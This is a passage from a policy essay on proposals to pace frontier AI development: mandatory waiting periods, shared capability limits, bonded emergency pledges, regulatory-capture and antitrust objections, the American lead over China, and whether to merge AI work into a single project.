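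His November outline has five parts. Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed private testers would examine the model. They would have access similar to an employee's. Companies could not proceed with models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improved to match. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

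The waiting period directly addresses the problem in the game, because no company loses ground to another if they all wait. It also leaves the model available for safety research, at least in the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

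In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once rapid self-improvement begins. Six 14-day waits would take 12 weeks, which he considers absurdly short, and six of the proposed legal waits would take 12 to 18 months. Lifland's estimates are lower than that partly because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

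Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research than rely on judging whether each model is safe enough. An inspector could probably count chips more reliably than predict a new model's behaviour. But a limit on computing power would also slow harmless research, and companies would keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

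OpenAI's proposal is more about how capable AI becomes than how fast it develops. Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also wrote that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that gives up human control.

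A shared limit needs a measure that every company accepts. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also give companies a reason to improve their models by methods that barely affect it. Kaplan's offer to work with OpenAI on the problem is encouraging, but the two companies are still some way from agreeing on a limit because they haven't agreed on how to measure capability.

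The employees' proposal came earlier and asked for less. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools could help even before anyone agrees how much to slow down, because a company that can check its rivals' behaviour has less reason to assume the worst. Managers can also see from the letter that many of their own staff might welcome a slower pace.

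Mengesha suggests an easier interim step. Companies would tell a public registry in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies, and could forfeit a bond if the emergency came and they did nothing. Each company would then know more about what its rivals would do. This would work best when developers already want to be careful but doubt that others will be. It would not remove the incentive to cheat when a company would gain a lot by cheating.

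### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that keep out competitors. He had already asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

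A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't. But OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can pause for weeks without permission and survive. They need a law for longer delays, but they should not skip short ones because that law doesn't exist.

People who disagree with Sacks about the danger share his suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks an unregulated race will produce the worst outcomes, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and asks whether the industry should police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause, in June, came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares.

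A self-interested company can still propose a good rule, so the details of a proposal matter more than the motive. Amodei's waiting period would restrict the leader first, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, and smaller companies would have time to catch up. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Mandatory testing is a more plausible route to regulatory capture, because large companies can afford departments to deal with testers and know the people who would write the tests.

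Smaller developers already have reason to complain about the government's voluntary process for reviewing models before release. The White House showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies in August, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government doesn't plan to publish it. The public doesn't know which models the process covers, what thresholds it uses or which "trusted partners" get early access.

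The process seems to leave out models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese ones that most worry officials in Washington. Developers of these models avoid a review of up to 30 days, but customers may come to prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, made a similar complaint and has co-sponsored a bill that would move oversight to a civilian agency, where the public could see and question it.

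If only a few companies know the standard for approval, nobody else can tell whether reviewers apply it equally. This is a serious fault, but it is easy to correct. The government can publish the thresholds, the deadlines and the grounds for an objection, though some test questions must stay secret so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

### Agreements between competitors

Competition law makes a voluntary agreement harder. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, and a promise between developers to delay their best models could look like such an agreement. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) presents the blunter view that companies should stop pretending the law must be suspended so that they can "form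 a cartel".

The critics have a point, because a safety pause and a cartel can look the same to customers, who see fewer products and less competition in both cases. A good motive may not be a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Altman's suggestion to his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its rivals therefore raised a legal problem as well as a practical one.

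Companies run less risk by sharing test methods or accident reports than by agreeing on release dates. A law is a better way to delay releases than a private agreement, because companies would be obeying a public rule that officials would have to explain and customers could challenge in court. A law would also bind developers that refused to join a private agreement.

### How much of a lead can America spend?

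American rules don't bind Chinese companies, and Parekh reports that Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A waiting period that delayed the most important advances by two to five months would use up between a sixth and five-sixths of that lead. This range is too wide to settle the argument, but it shows that American developers could wait a short time without falling behind, though they couldn't pause for several years unless China slowed down too.

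When a leading company slows down, its lead might shrink by less than the length of the delay, because its rivals learn from its products and would have less to copy. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips to slow Chinese developers. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, has opposed him all year over China and open-source AI, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips, and Amodei's company competes with Chinese models, so neither man is neutral.

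Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many more years than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree partly about how hard the technical problem is. American law could provide most of the time needed if a year of careful work would be enough, but if the work takes ten years, a domestic law can only allow more time for diplomacy.

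The two governments have at least begun to talk. Amodei welcomed a new hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it doesn't slow anybody down.

### One joint project or several rivals?

Some people would end the race between American companies by merging their most advanced work into a single project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Others imagine an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Unlike the commission, which wanted to win a race, they usually want to stop one.

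A single American project would end the competition between American companies, so none would skip a review to beat a domestic rival. It would also remove the unilateralist's curse within the country, because only one organisation could act. But it could worsen the race with China, whose leaders would probably see a government project as a military programme and might respond with one of their own.

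The effect of a joint project on security depends on how attractive a target it becomes. If five companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having its model stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent. A single project with the same protection would have a 10 per cent chance. It would attract more spies but could also afford better guards, and its risk would have to more than quadruple to exceed that of five separate companies. However, a successful thief would get every company's best work at once.

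The risk of concentrated power is the strongest argument for keeping several developers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps to "prevent a concentration of power". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, goes further and argues that the real danger is a few companies controlling AI, not AI itself. Both companies have an interest in this argument because they would lose their independence in a merger, but that doesn't make it wrong. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson also concluded in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) that centralising the work would probably be a mistake, mainly because of the power it would give to whoever ran it.

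Rivals also strengthen internal checks. OpenAI's staff could force the board to take Altman back in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire them. Employees could also threaten to quit over a reckless executive, but not if there were only one project to work for. With a single project, outsiders would also lose their best source of comparison. When OpenAI paused in August and Anthropic did not, journalists could ask both companies why. A single project could describe whatever it did as the only reasonable choice.

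Several companies can keep their own staff, research and internal vetoes while a public agency holds one more veto over the few most dangerous steps. Aviation works roughly this way, with competing manufacturers and a common certifier. The agency's veto would slow the race without putting all the models under one management. The agency would need its own engineers, and a mistake in its tests would affect every company at once.
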